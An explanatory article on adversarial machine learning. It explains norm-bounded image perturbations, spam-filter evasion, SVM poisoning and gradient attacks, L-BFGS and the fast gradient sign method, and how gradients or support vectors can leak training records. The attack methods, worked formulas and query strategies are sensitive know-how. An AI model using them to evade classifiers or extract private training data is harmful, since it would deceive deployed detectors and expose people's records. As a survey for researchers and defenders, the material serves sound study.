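# Imperceptible adversarial perturbations on image classifiers, and their relation to attacks that extract private information

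## Image classifiers, small perturbations and two kinds of attack

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and gives it one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings are adjusted during training on many labelled examples. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a picture, chosen to make the classifier mislabel it and often too slight for a person to notice. Adversarial machine learning, the field that studies attacks on systems that learn from data, covers these perturbations. It also covers attacks that use the classifier's answers to find out something private, such as whether a particular patient's scan was among the training pictures. It is an open question whether the two kinds of attacker need to know the same things about the trained model.

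### From picture to label

A digital colour picture is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. Files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to put them between 0 and 1. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, so it has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. These numbers form a vector x, which is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A perturbation r is a vector of the same length, and the perturbed picture is x + r.

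The classifier is a function f(x; θ) of an image x and parameters θ, also called weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. There are often millions of them. For each class, the network computes a raw score. The softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so that they are positive and add up to one. People read the results as probabilities and call them confidence scores. The predicted label is the class with the highest confidence score. If x changes gradually from a picture labelled "cat" to a picture labelled "dog", the predicted label changes somewhere along the way. The inputs at which it changes make up the decision boundary, and an attacker who wants a wrong label has to move x across that boundary.

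The loss, J, measures how bad a prediction is, given the correct label y. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. It is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, and 2.30 when it is 0.1. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, describes training as a search for the θ with the smallest average loss on the training examples. This average stands in for the loss on all the pictures the model will ever be given, which the designer cares about but nobody can compute. Because training directly lowers the loss only on the training pictures, a model can behave differently on them than on new ones.

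### Two gradients

The loss depends on the picture and on the weights, so it has two gradients. The input gradient, ∂J/∂x, gives the rate at which the loss rises as each of the 3,072 pixel values rises, with the weights held fixed. The parameter gradient, ∂J/∂θ, gives the same rate for each weight, with the picture held fixed. Training lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the weights a little against the parameter gradient. An attacker who wants the classifier to make a mistake moves the pixels along the input gradient, which raises the loss.

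A very small classifier makes the difference concrete. Take two classes, coded y = +1 and y = −1, a score z = w·x + b with weights w and a constant b, and the loss ln(1 + e^(−yz)). Write s for −y/(1 + e^(yz)), the rate at which the loss changes with the score. Then

- ∂J/∂x = s·w
- ∂J/∂w = s·x
- ∂J/∂b = s

The input gradient is a multiple of the weights w, so anyone who obtains it learns their direction. The parameter gradient is a multiple of the picture, so anyone who obtains the parameter gradients for a picture they have never seen can recover it exactly by dividing the second line by the third. These relations are much less direct in deep networks, but input gradients still tend to carry information about the function, and parameter gradients about the data.

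An attacker who can see only the model's scores can estimate each entry of the input gradient by slightly changing the corresponding pixel value and measuring how the loss changes. No comparable method works for the parameter gradient, because queries don't change the weights of a finished model.

### How small is small

The size of the perturbation r has to be limited, because an unlimited change could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and "dog" would then be the correct label. Researchers measure the size of r with a norm, a rule that turns a list of numbers into one length.

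- L0 counts the entries of r that are not zero, and so the number of values that the attacker touched.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, the ordinary straight-line distance.
- L∞ is the largest single entry, ignoring its sign.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example, which is a picture x′ that the model misclassifies and whose distance from a natural picture x is at most some small ε, the perturbation budget. An attacker can search for the perturbation within the budget that gives the highest loss, or drop the budget and search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Solving either problem exactly usually takes too much computation, so published figures depend on the best attack that somebody tried. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model still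 labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. It is an upper bound, because a better attack can only lower it.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public ranking of classifiers by robust accuracy, with a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. Its most commonly reported task is CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, which allows each pixel value to change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) also lists the ranking's L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and an L∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs.

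These numbers are hard to compare by eye. An attacker who uses the whole L∞ budget on a CIFAR-10 picture changes all 3,072 values by 8/255, or about 0.0314, and the L2 length of that perturbation is

√(3,072 × (8/255)²) = √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.43 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74.

| Perturbation of a CIFAR-10 picture | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| Every value moves by 2.3/255 | 3,072 | 0.50 | 0.009 |
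| One value moves by 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The full L∞ perturbation is about 3.5 times as long as the L2 budget allows. The single large change in the last row fits within the L2 budget but is 16 times the L∞ budget. Neither budget contains the other, so a classifier that withstands perturbations within one may fail against those within the other. The L2 length of a full L∞ perturbation also grows with image resolution. On an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a full perturbation of 4/255 has an L2 length of about 6.1, although each value changes by half as much as in CIFAR-10.

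None of these lengths measures what a person sees. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) adopted all three partly because earlier work had used them, and acknowledged that "No distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity". A slight rotation or shift is almost invisible but produces a large norm, as *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out, while removing a few important edges can change what a person sees even though the norm is small. Norms also weight every pixel equally, unlike human vision. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) replaces the norm with a distance between the internal activations that two pictures produce in a neural network. That distance tracks human similarity judgements fairly well, but it is also an approximation. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark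 for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that simple detectors catch nearly all AutoAttack perturbations at the standard budget of 8/255, and calls that budget unrealistically strong.

Carlini and colleagues accept that norm-bounded attackers do not match real ones. They defend the budgets as a minimum test, arguing that a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom. People who attack systems for gain seem to care little about norms. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had used simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring.

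### Wrong outputs and private information

A manipulation attack aims to make a model produce a wrong output. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label, from targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the label. An attacker can also manipulate a model by tampering with its training data, which is called poisoning. Poisoning has its own literature, and "manipulation" below refers only to evasion, which means changing the input to a trained model.

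An extraction attack is an attempt to obtain private information. In membership inference, the attacker decides whether a given record was in the training set. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs an input, or a hidden attribute of one, that the model associates with a person or a class. In model extraction, the attacker queries the model to recover its parameters or build a working copy.

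The report by Vassilev and colleagues is the standard taxonomy of these attacks. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the current edition in March 2025 as AI 100-2. The report sorts attacks on models that make predictions, as opposed to those that generate text or pictures, mainly by the property that the attacker violates. Evasion is an integrity violation, in which the system produces outputs that suit the attacker. Privacy compromises include membership inference, data reconstruction (where the report discusses model inversion), model extraction and property inference, which targets overall facts about the training set, such as the share of records with some sensitive attribute. The third main category, availability breakdown, covers attempts to make a system slow or useless. NIST's publication page for the report has carried a notice since June 2025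 of an error on the page that contains the index of attacks. The body of the report puts evasion and the privacy attacks under the same headings, so their classification does not depend on the index.

"Privacy" is a broad term for this second group of attacks. A company's weights are a trade secret, and a rival who copies them doesn't directly violate any individual's privacy. Vassilev and colleagues say that they follow the field's custom in using the term, where the traditional term in computer security would be "confidentiality".

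The taxonomy defines each attacker's goal but gives only a hint of what each attacker needs. It lists query access, the ability to submit inputs and read the predictions, under both black-box evasion and the privacy attacks.

### What an attacker may know

Knowledge of a model comes in at least seven kinds.

- Predicted labels. With label-only access, an attacker learns on which side of the decision boundary an input lies.
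- Confidence scores. With score access, an attacker can also compute the loss of any picture whose correct label they know.
- Input gradients. An attacker can estimate these from scores, or read them off exactly if a service publishes them as an explanation of its predictions.
- Parameters. Together with the network's architecture, these give the attacker labels, scores and both gradients for any picture in hand, without a single query to the owner.
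- The data distribution. An attacker who can gather pictures similar to the training pictures can train models at home. A surrogate model stands in for the target. A shadow model is one whose training set the attacker knows, and it teaches the attacker how members and non-members of a training set differ.
- The other training records. Some researchers assume an attacker who knows every training record except one, and ask what the model gives away about the last.
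- The training settings. These include the architecture, the optimiser, the number of passes over the data and the random choices made along the way, and they let an attacker imitate the training run.

The first four run roughly from weaker to stronger. The last three don't fit this order, because a person can download all the weights of a published model without knowing anything about its training records, and a hospital employee may know many of those records without ever seeing the weights. The last three are not wholly independent of the first four, though, since an attacker with all the data, all the settings and the same random choices could in principle rerun the training and obtain the weights.

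The terms "white-box" and "black-box" blur this because papers define them differently. In their general definition, Vassilev and colleagues give a white-box attacker full knowledge of the system, including the training data, and call an attacker who has the parameters but not the data gray-box. In their chapters on evasion and membership inference, "white-box" means knowledge of only the architecture and parameters. Papernot and colleagues use the term for anyone with some inside information, such as the weights or part of the training data. Carlini and colleagues treat access to the training data as a degree of black-box access. An attacker who has the training data but not the weights is therefore white-box under Papernot and colleagues' definition and black-box under Carlini and colleagues'.

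The term "white-box" is clearer if it refers only to access to all the parameters, with access to data and settings stated separately. Confusing these kinds of access does little harm when discussing manipulation, because an attacker with the weights can compute the gradient for the input image, and the training set adds little to that. For extraction, the distinction can determine whether there is anything left to extract. An attacker who holds the whole training set has no membership left to infer, and one who holds the parameters already has the model. Papernot and colleagues call white-box attacks on a model's confidentiality trivial for this reason in the 2018 version of their survey.

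### Three testable questions

Whether manipulation and extraction require the same knowledge of a model is too vague a question to test as it stands, but it can be split into three questions that experiments can test.

1. Does access that suffices for one goal suffice for the other?
2. Does one goal need access that the other does not?
3. Do both attacks exploit the same properties of the learned function?

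The easiest claim to show is that a given level of access is sufficient for an attack. An experimenter fixes the access, say to labels only, and runs both attacks on the same model. A single success shows that the access is sufficient for that attack. The result means little without the number of queries, because an attack that takes ten queries and one that takes a million can both count as label-only.

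It is harder to show that an attacker needs a particular kind of knowledge. An experimenter can withhold one kind at a time and see which attacks fail, but this shows only that the known attacks fail without it. Carlini and colleagues make the same complaint about defences, where the claim to establish is that no attack works. There is some reason to expect knowledge of the data distribution to matter more for membership inference than for manipulation. An attacker who perturbs an image can submit it and see at once whether the label changed, whereas one who guesses that a record was in the training set gets no such confirmation and has to learn from another source how the model behaves on members.

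For the third question, the experimenter changes the model and leaves the access alone. Two training methods suit the purpose. Adversarial training uses perturbed pictures with their correct labels, so that predictions stay correct within the budget. Differential privacy is a guarantee that adding or removing one training record barely changes the distribution of a procedure's outputs. For a randomised training procedure A, any two training sets T and T′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results, it requires

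Pr[A(T) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(T′) ∈ S] + δ,

where δ is a small allowance for failure and ε is a privacy budget, unrelated to the perturbation budget that shares its letter. Adversarial training limits what a small change to an *input* can do to a prediction, and differential privacy limits what a small change to the *training set* can do to the model. If the two attacks exploit the same properties, a method that weakens one attack should also affect the other. Even then the inference needs care, because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures too, and that alone could alter what a model leaks.

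## 2004 to 2014: attacks on spam filters and support vector machines

Early research on evasion dealt with email. By 2004 many spam filters used naive Bayes, a statistical method that weights each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail. If the features x₁, …, xₙ record which words a message contains, its score is

ln [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σᵢ ln [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)],

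and the filter blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold. This is a linear classifier, because each word contributes a fixed amount regardless of the other words. Spammers found that they could lower the score by adding words that are common in legitimate mail.

### Good words

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described spam filtering as a game between a spammer and a filter. Each change to a message has a cost for the spammer, and each message that gets through earns a fixed reward. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that lowers the message's spam score to the filter's threshold, and leaves the message unchanged if that cost exceeds the reward. The filter then responds by identifying, for each incoming message, which original spam messages a spammer would have turned into it, and counting their probabilities towards the probability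 of spam.

They tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the filter that anticipated the spammer missed 93. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the anticipating filter missed 164. The improvement depends on the generous assumptions that the spammer knows every weight in the original filter but does not suspect that the filter will adapt, and that the filter knows the exact penalty the spammer incurs for each change. Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides take repeated turns, and the game never reached a stable state. Words that spammers had used heavily in one round stopped looking legitimate in the next,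 and became useful again once the spammers had dropped them.

Real spammers rarely know a filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how well a spammer could evade a filter without knowing them. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteers had labelled. Both filters add up word weights, but maximum entropy chooses the weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible.

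In a passive attack, the spammer has no contact with the filter and has to guess which words will help a message get through. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained them. Words worked much better if they were common in ordinary English text, such as news articles, and rare in a public archive of spam.

In an active attack, the spammer sends test messages and sees which ones the filter blocks. The spammer first changes a legitimate message into spam one word at a time until the filter blocks it. This version lies just past the decision boundary. The spammer then adds each dictionary word to it in turn, and any word that gets it through is a good word. In a longer procedure, the spammer also finds words that make messages more likely to be blocked, and uses them to rank the good words by strength.

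| Attack | Naive Bayes: words added (queries) | Maximum entropy: words added (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, from word frequencies | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Active, first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Active, strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The table gives the number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam through. An attacker who knew the data distribution could attack the filter without querying it, but needed far fewer words if they could query the filter and see only its labels. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, but it was easier to defeat with queries because it gave a few words very large weights.

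Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. The active attacks reduced the amount of spam the filters blocked by between 63% and 99.9%. After retraining on altered messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. This retraining resembled later adversarial training. However, the test messages used the same lists of good words as the retraining messages, so the experiment doesn't show how well the filters would have worked against a new list.

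### The price of a near-optimal evasion

An attacker who adds good words learns something about the filter's weights along the way. In a companion paper, Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how much an attacker has to learn. Their attacker starts with an ideal message xᴬ, which the filter blocks, and one message that the filter lets through. The attacker may submit any input and see its label. Changing the ideal message has a cost,

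a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᴬ|,

where aᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any input that the filter lets through. The attacker wants an input whose cost is within some factor of that minimum, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than a fixed power of the number of features.

When the features are continuous, their attack extracts a copy of the model and then uses it to evade the classifier. The attacker finds a point very close to the boundary, then changes each feature in turn until the label changes. Features with larger weights need smaller changes, so the sizes of these changes determine all the weights up to a common scale. For a linear classifier, the evasion with the lowest penalty changes only the feature with the largest ratio of weight to penalty per unit of change. The attacker can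 therefore get as close to the minimum penalty as desired with polynomially many queries.

Most spam filters record only whether each word is present, which makes full knowledge of the filter harder to obtain. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given word can ever change the label of any message is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Evasion remains feasible if every change counts equally. The attacker starts from the message that got through and lists the changes that separate it from the ideal spam message. The attacker then repeatedly undoes one change, or replaces two with one, whenever the filter would still let the message through. When no such step remains, the message has at most twice as many changes as the best possible one. If a message with fewer than half as many changes could get through, at least one of its changes would be strong enough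 to replace two of the attacker's weakest, and the procedure would not have stopped.

In trials on the Hotmail filters, the results were well within this guarantee. More than half of the successful runs came within 17% of the minimal cost, and the worst exceeded it by 50%. The attack needed many queries, though. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median run against naive Bayes took 261,000 queries and ended with 23 changed words. With only the 1,000 most common words, it took 25,000 queries and ended with 34 changed words. These figures exclude the 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy in which the attacker never found a starting pair of messages, one on each side of the boundary.

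### Evasion without a copy of the boundary

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, proved that an attacker can find a near-optimal evasion without reverse-engineering the classifier. Their proof applies to classifiers for which either the blocked inputs or the permitted inputs form a convex set, meaning one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. This family includes linear filters but is much wider, also covering detectors that raise an alarm at anything outside a sphere around normal behaviour.

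The proof is simplest when the blocked set is convex. Consider all the inputs that cost at most C to reach from xᴬ. With two features they form a diamond, and each of its four corners changes just one feature. With D features the shape has 2D corners. The attacker queries the corners, and there are two possible outcomes:

- If the filter blocks every corner, it must block the whole shape, because every point in it is a weighted average of the corners. Any successful evasion must therefore cost more than C.
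- If the filter lets a corner through, that corner is itself a successful evasion at cost C.

Either way, the attacker has narrowed the range that contains the minimal cost. The next value of C is the geometric mean of the highest cost known to be too low and the lowest known to be enough. If the ratio between those two costs is G at the start, the attacker gets within a factor 1 + τ of the minimum after

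log₂ ( log₂ G / log₂(1 + τ) )

rounds, rounded up. Suppose a classifier has 3,072 features, as many as a CIFAR-10 picture has pixel values, and the two costs initially differ by a factor of 1,000. To get within 10% of the minimum, the attacker needs seven rounds of at most 6,144 queries, or 43,008 in all.

These queries reveal very little about the rest of the boundary. The attacker only searches along lines that change one feature, and can abandon a line as soon as another is found to need a smaller change. Reverse-engineering a general convex set can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features, according to an earlier result that Nelson and colleagues cite. For this family of classifiers, then, an attacker who sees only labels can evade detection with a polynomial number of queries, but in the worst case cannot recover the boundary with that many. The result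 separates manipulation from one form of model extraction. An attacker who only wanted a copy that agreed with the filter on ordinary email might need far fewer queries than one who wanted the whole boundary. The theorem also has no bearing on membership inference, since the classifier is fixed and the argument doesn't involve its training data.

The guarantee is much weaker in other settings. If the permitted set is the convex one, a diamond can touch it along a side while all the diamond's corners remain blocked. Nelson and colleagues use random sampling for this case, and the number of queries grows roughly as D⁵, which is polynomial but is about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ for 3,072 features.

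The choice of cost matters even more. The diamond comes from the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. Research on image classifiers mostly uses L2 and L∞, and for those norms the corners of a diamond no longer give a tight enough bound. When the blocked set is convex and the attacker measures cost in L2, Nelson and colleagues proved that every algorithm needs at least

[ (1 + τ)² / ((1 + τ)² − 1) ]^((D − 2)/2)

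queries in the worst case. Merely to guarantee a perturbation within twice the minimal length, with 3,072 features, an attacker would need (4/3)¹⁵³⁵ queries, which is more than 10¹⁹¹. They found a similar exponential bound for L∞. These bounds apply to an attacker who wants a guarantee against every classifier in the family. They don't rule out attacks that usually find a small perturbation against the classifiers people actually train.

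The query count also makes the attack look more realistic than it is, because the attack assumes that the attacker can submit any list of feature values, whereas a spammer has to write an email that produces them. For an image, a corner of the diamond would mean changing one pixel value by a large amount, possibly beyond the range that a pixel can take. Nelson and colleagues left open whether similar guarantees hold for support vector machines, whose boundaries can curve so that neither side is convex.

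### Support vector machines

A support vector machine, or SVM, separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible between them. Its decision function is

g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b.

Here xᵢ is a training example, yᵢ is its label (+1 or −1), and b is a constant. The kernel k measures how similar two inputs are. Training sets the weights αᵢ, which are never negative. The sign of g(x) gives the predicted label. Most training examples usually have αᵢ = 0. The rest, called support vectors, lie near the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

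*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio et al., 2012) describes an attack on the training stage. The attacker adds one example to the training set, starting from a copy of an existing example with its label flipped. The attacker then computes how the classifier's error on a separate validation set would change if the added example moved slightly, and moves it in the direction that raises the error. This is gradient ascent, but the calculation must account for retraining, because moving one example can change all the weights αᵢ. To keep this tractable, the method assumes that a small move doesn't change which of the other examples are support vectors.

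According to the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a single poisoned example raised the error on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, to between 15% and 20%. The survey notes that the attacker needs the training data, the validation data and the settings of the learning algorithm. Cruder poisoning can work with less precise knowledge if the attacker controls more of the data. Nelson and colleagues had earlier made the SpamBayes filter unusable by controlling 1% of its training messages.

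### Following the gradient

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) changed the input rather than the training data. Their attacker makes the classifier's score g(x), where positive values mean "malicious", as low as possible while staying within a distance d_max of the original input. The attacker uses the whole distance allowed to get a confident mistake, because the defender could catch an input just across the boundary by slightly adjusting the threshold. Lowd and Meek's attacker instead looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake.

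The attack needs the gradient of g with respect to the input, which for an SVM is

∇g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ ∇k(x, xᵢ).

A common kernel is the radial basis function (RBF), k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), which equals 1 when the two inputs are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Its gradient with respect to x is −2γ k(x, xᵢ)(x − xᵢ).

A classifier with two support vectors is small enough to work through by hand. Let γ = 0.5 and b = 0, and let the support vectors be (1, 0) with label +1 and (−1, 0) with label −1, both with α = 1. At the point (0.5, 0),

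- g = e^(−0.125) − e^(−1.125) ≈ 0.88 − 0.32 ≈ 0.56
- the first entry of ∇g is 0.5 × 0.88 + 1.5 × 0.32 ≈ 0.93, and the second is 0.

The classifier labels the point +1, and the quickest way to lower g is to move left. A step of length 0.6 leads to (−0.1, 0), where g ≈ 0.55 − 0.67 ≈ −0.12, so the label changes. The boundary is only 0.5 from the starting point. Dividing g by the slope at the starting point slightly overestimates this distance, at 0.60, because the slope gets steeper along the way.

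The same classifier also shows how gradient descent can fail. At (2, 0), g is about 0.60 and the slope is about −0.57, so moving *right* lowers g. An attacker who follows the gradient moves away from both training examples into empty space, where g approaches zero but never becomes negative. Biggio and colleagues had this difficulty in mind when they added a density term to the attacker's objective:

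F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h).

The sum runs over n legitimate examples the attacker has collected, h sets how far each example's influence reaches, and λ sets the strength of the term. Minimising F pulls the input towards places where legitimate examples are common. In the small example, suppose the attacker has one legitimate example at (−1, 0) and uses the same kernel for the density term. With λ = 20, the slope of F at (2, 0) is about +0.09, so the attacker now moves left and eventually crosses the boundary. This route is longer and may exceed d_max.

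Biggio and colleagues considered attackers with two levels of knowledge. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the trained model and computes g and its gradient directly. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the features and the type of classifier but has neither the model nor its training data. This attacker collects examples similar to the training data, labels them by querying the target if it accepts queries, and trains a surrogate model on them. The attacker then looks for an input that fools the surrogate, in the hope that it will also fool the target. Other researchers later used surrogates to attack deep networks.

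To demonstrate the attack visually, the researchers trained a linear SVM to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, then changed the pixels of a 3 by gradient descent. *AdversariaLib* (2016), which describes a software library for such attacks, shows the digit when g first stops being positive and again after further steps. The SVM labels both versions as 7. To a person, the altered digit was still obviously a 3, as *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) notes in its summary of the experiment. The attack limited the distance to keep the attacker's effort realistic, not to make the changes invisible. Visible changes were acceptable as long as the digit was still readable.

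The main experiment used malicious PDF files. Removing content from such a file may break it, but inserting new objects is easy, so the attack could only increase feature values, and d_max limited the insertions. Biggio and colleagues concluded that attackers could easily evade detectors of this kind. Against neural networks, the attack rarely worked without the density term, but with it an attacker with perfect knowledge was highly successful. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), another survey, concludes from the limited-knowledge attack that an attacker who doesn't know the decision function can still evade the classifier by learning a surrogate.

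Against neural networks, an attacker with the exact gradient still did much better after adding information about the data distribution, which suggests that knowing the weights may not be enough. This doesn't prove that the information was necessary. It was added as a density term to help a search that got stuck, and a better search might have succeeded without it.

### Training records inside the model

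Biggio and colleagues listed the training set and the trained model as separate things that an attacker might know. For an SVM with an RBF kernel, the two overlap, because computing the decision function g(x) requires the support vectors, which are training records. Anyone who receives a working copy of the model in this form also receives the feature values of those records. If the SVM was trained on medical scans with pixels as features, the model file contains some of the patients' scans. An attacker with perfect knowledge can therefore use the same file to compute the gradient for an evasion attack and to read private records.

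The disclosure is incomplete. A record that appears among the support vectors was certainly in the training set, but a record that doesn't appear may have been there too, with αᵢ = 0. It also depends on the kernel. With a linear kernel, k(x, xᵢ) = x·xᵢ, the whole sum collapses to

g(x) = w·x + b, where w = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ.

The owner can publish w and b and delete the support vectors. The classifier then makes the same predictions and is just as easy to evade, but its file contains only one weighted combination of the records. Two people can therefore have all the parameters needed for evasion but hold different amounts of training data.

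An attacker may not need the file if the service reveals input gradients. With an RBF kernel and a single support vector x₁, the gradient at any point x lies along the line through x and x₁. An attacker can therefore take gradients at two points that aren't in line with x₁ and recover x₁, which is a training record, from where the two lines cross. This method fails with hundreds of support vectors because each gradient combines contributions from all of them, but the gradient still depends on where the records lie.

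*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) brought evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks into one framework. Its co-authors included Nelson and Rubinstein, who had worked on the query proofs. The chapter demonstrates all three kinds of attack on SVMs in security applications and discusses whether a designer who expects each attack can counter it. It describes privacy breaches as attempts to gain information about a classifier's internal parameters, while *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* describes the privacy attack on SVMs as an attempt to breach the confidentiality of the training data. For an RBF model, the two descriptions can refer to the same act, because the support vectors are both model parameters and training records. Deep networks don't store their training examples this way, and recovering images from their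 weights takes a separate reconstruction attack.

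## 2013 to 2017: gradient attacks on deep image classifiers

By 2013 deep neural networks were the most accurate image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that, for every network they studied and every picture they tried, a hardly visible change could produce a wrong label. This contradicted the natural assumption that a network which labelled a picture correctly would give a nearly identical picture the same label. Over the next four years, researchers used the input gradient, as Biggio and colleagues had done with support vector machines, to find such changes faster and make them smaller.

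### The smallest change for a chosen label

Szegedy and colleagues start with a picture x and choose a wrong label l. They look for the perturbation r that solves

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and 0 ≤ xᵢ + rᵢ ≤ 1 for every i,

where f gives the predicted label. The condition on the label makes this hard. The label stays the same until the picture crosses the decision boundary and then changes all at once, so an optimiser has no slope to follow. They therefore solved an easier problem:

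minimise c‖r‖₂ + J(x + r, l) subject to 0 ≤ xᵢ + rᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

Here J(x + r, l) is the loss computed as if l were the correct label, so lowering it makes l more probable. The constant c sets how heavily longer perturbations are penalized. If c is very large, the best r is close to zero and the label does not change, while a very small c produces the label l with an r that is longer than necessary. The attacker therefore solves the problem for a series of values of c and keeps the shortest perturbation that makes the network output l.

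For each value of c, they used box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimisation method that evaluates a function and its gradient at a series of points and estimates the function's curvature from the changes in the gradient. The box constraint keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. The procedure would find the exact answer if the loss were convex, but a deep network's loss isn't convex, so the length of the r it finds is only an upper bound on the length of the smallest perturbation.

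The perturbations were tiny. Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the root-mean-square change in pixel values. On AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, it averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, or about 1.7 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph in their published examples "ostrich".

Random noise the size of an adversarial perturbation causes almost no errors. One MNIST network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, labelled all its training digits correctly, but the attack made it mislabel every one with an average distortion of 0.058. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, and raising the standard deviation to 0.3, about five times the attack's average distortion, caused errors on 5% of the digits.

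Adversarial perturbations also fooled a linear softmax classifier with no hidden layers, at an average distortion of 0.062. A strong penalty on large weights raised the average distortion needed to 0.14, but also raised the classifier's error on ordinary test digits from 7.4% to 20%.

Szegedy and colleagues also calculated upper bounds on how much each layer of AlexNet could enlarge a change in its input. The bounds for the eight layers with trained weights range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. A small product would have ruled out damaging perturbations, but, as they pointed out, a large one doesn't prove that such perturbations exist, because there may be no single perturbation that reaches the maximum in every layer.

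Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks that the researchers had trained separately, which later let attackers work without access to their target.

### One step along the sign of the gradient

L-BFGS needs many gradients for each picture. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) needed only one, because they changed the goal from finding the smallest perturbation to finding the one that raises the loss the most within a fixed L∞ budget ε.

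Close to x, the loss is approximately a linear function of the perturbation. Writing g for the input gradient ∂J/∂x, the first-order expansion is

J(x + r, y) ≈ J(x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢrᵢ.

An L∞ budget lets the attacker choose each rᵢ separately between −ε and ε. The product gᵢrᵢ is largest when rᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and its full permitted size. The best perturbation is therefore

r = ε · sign(∂J/∂x),

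and it raises the approximate loss by ε Σᵢ|gᵢ|. This is the fast gradient sign method. With an L2 budget, the same argument gives r = ε g/‖g‖₂, which points along the gradient itself. To compute the gradient, the attacker runs backpropagation once, which means applying the chain rule backwards through the layers from the loss to the pixels.

For a two-class linear classifier the method is exact. Suppose that the score is z = w·x + b, that each of the 3,072 weights is either 0.01 or −0.01, and that ε = 8/255. If every pixel value moves in the direction that its weight makes harmful, the changes add up to

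3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of them cancel. The typical shift is then

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017.

The two perturbations have the same size in every norm, but the aligned one moves the score about 55 times as far as the random one. The aligned perturbation moves a picture's score from 0.5 to −0.46, which changes its label. The random one nearly always leaves the score between 0.46 and 0.54. Random changes would have to be about 55 times larger to move the score as far, and they would then exceed the whole range of a pixel value.

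If the average size of a weight is m and there are n inputs, the aligned shift is εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur in them, but other researchers later disputed this hypothesis.

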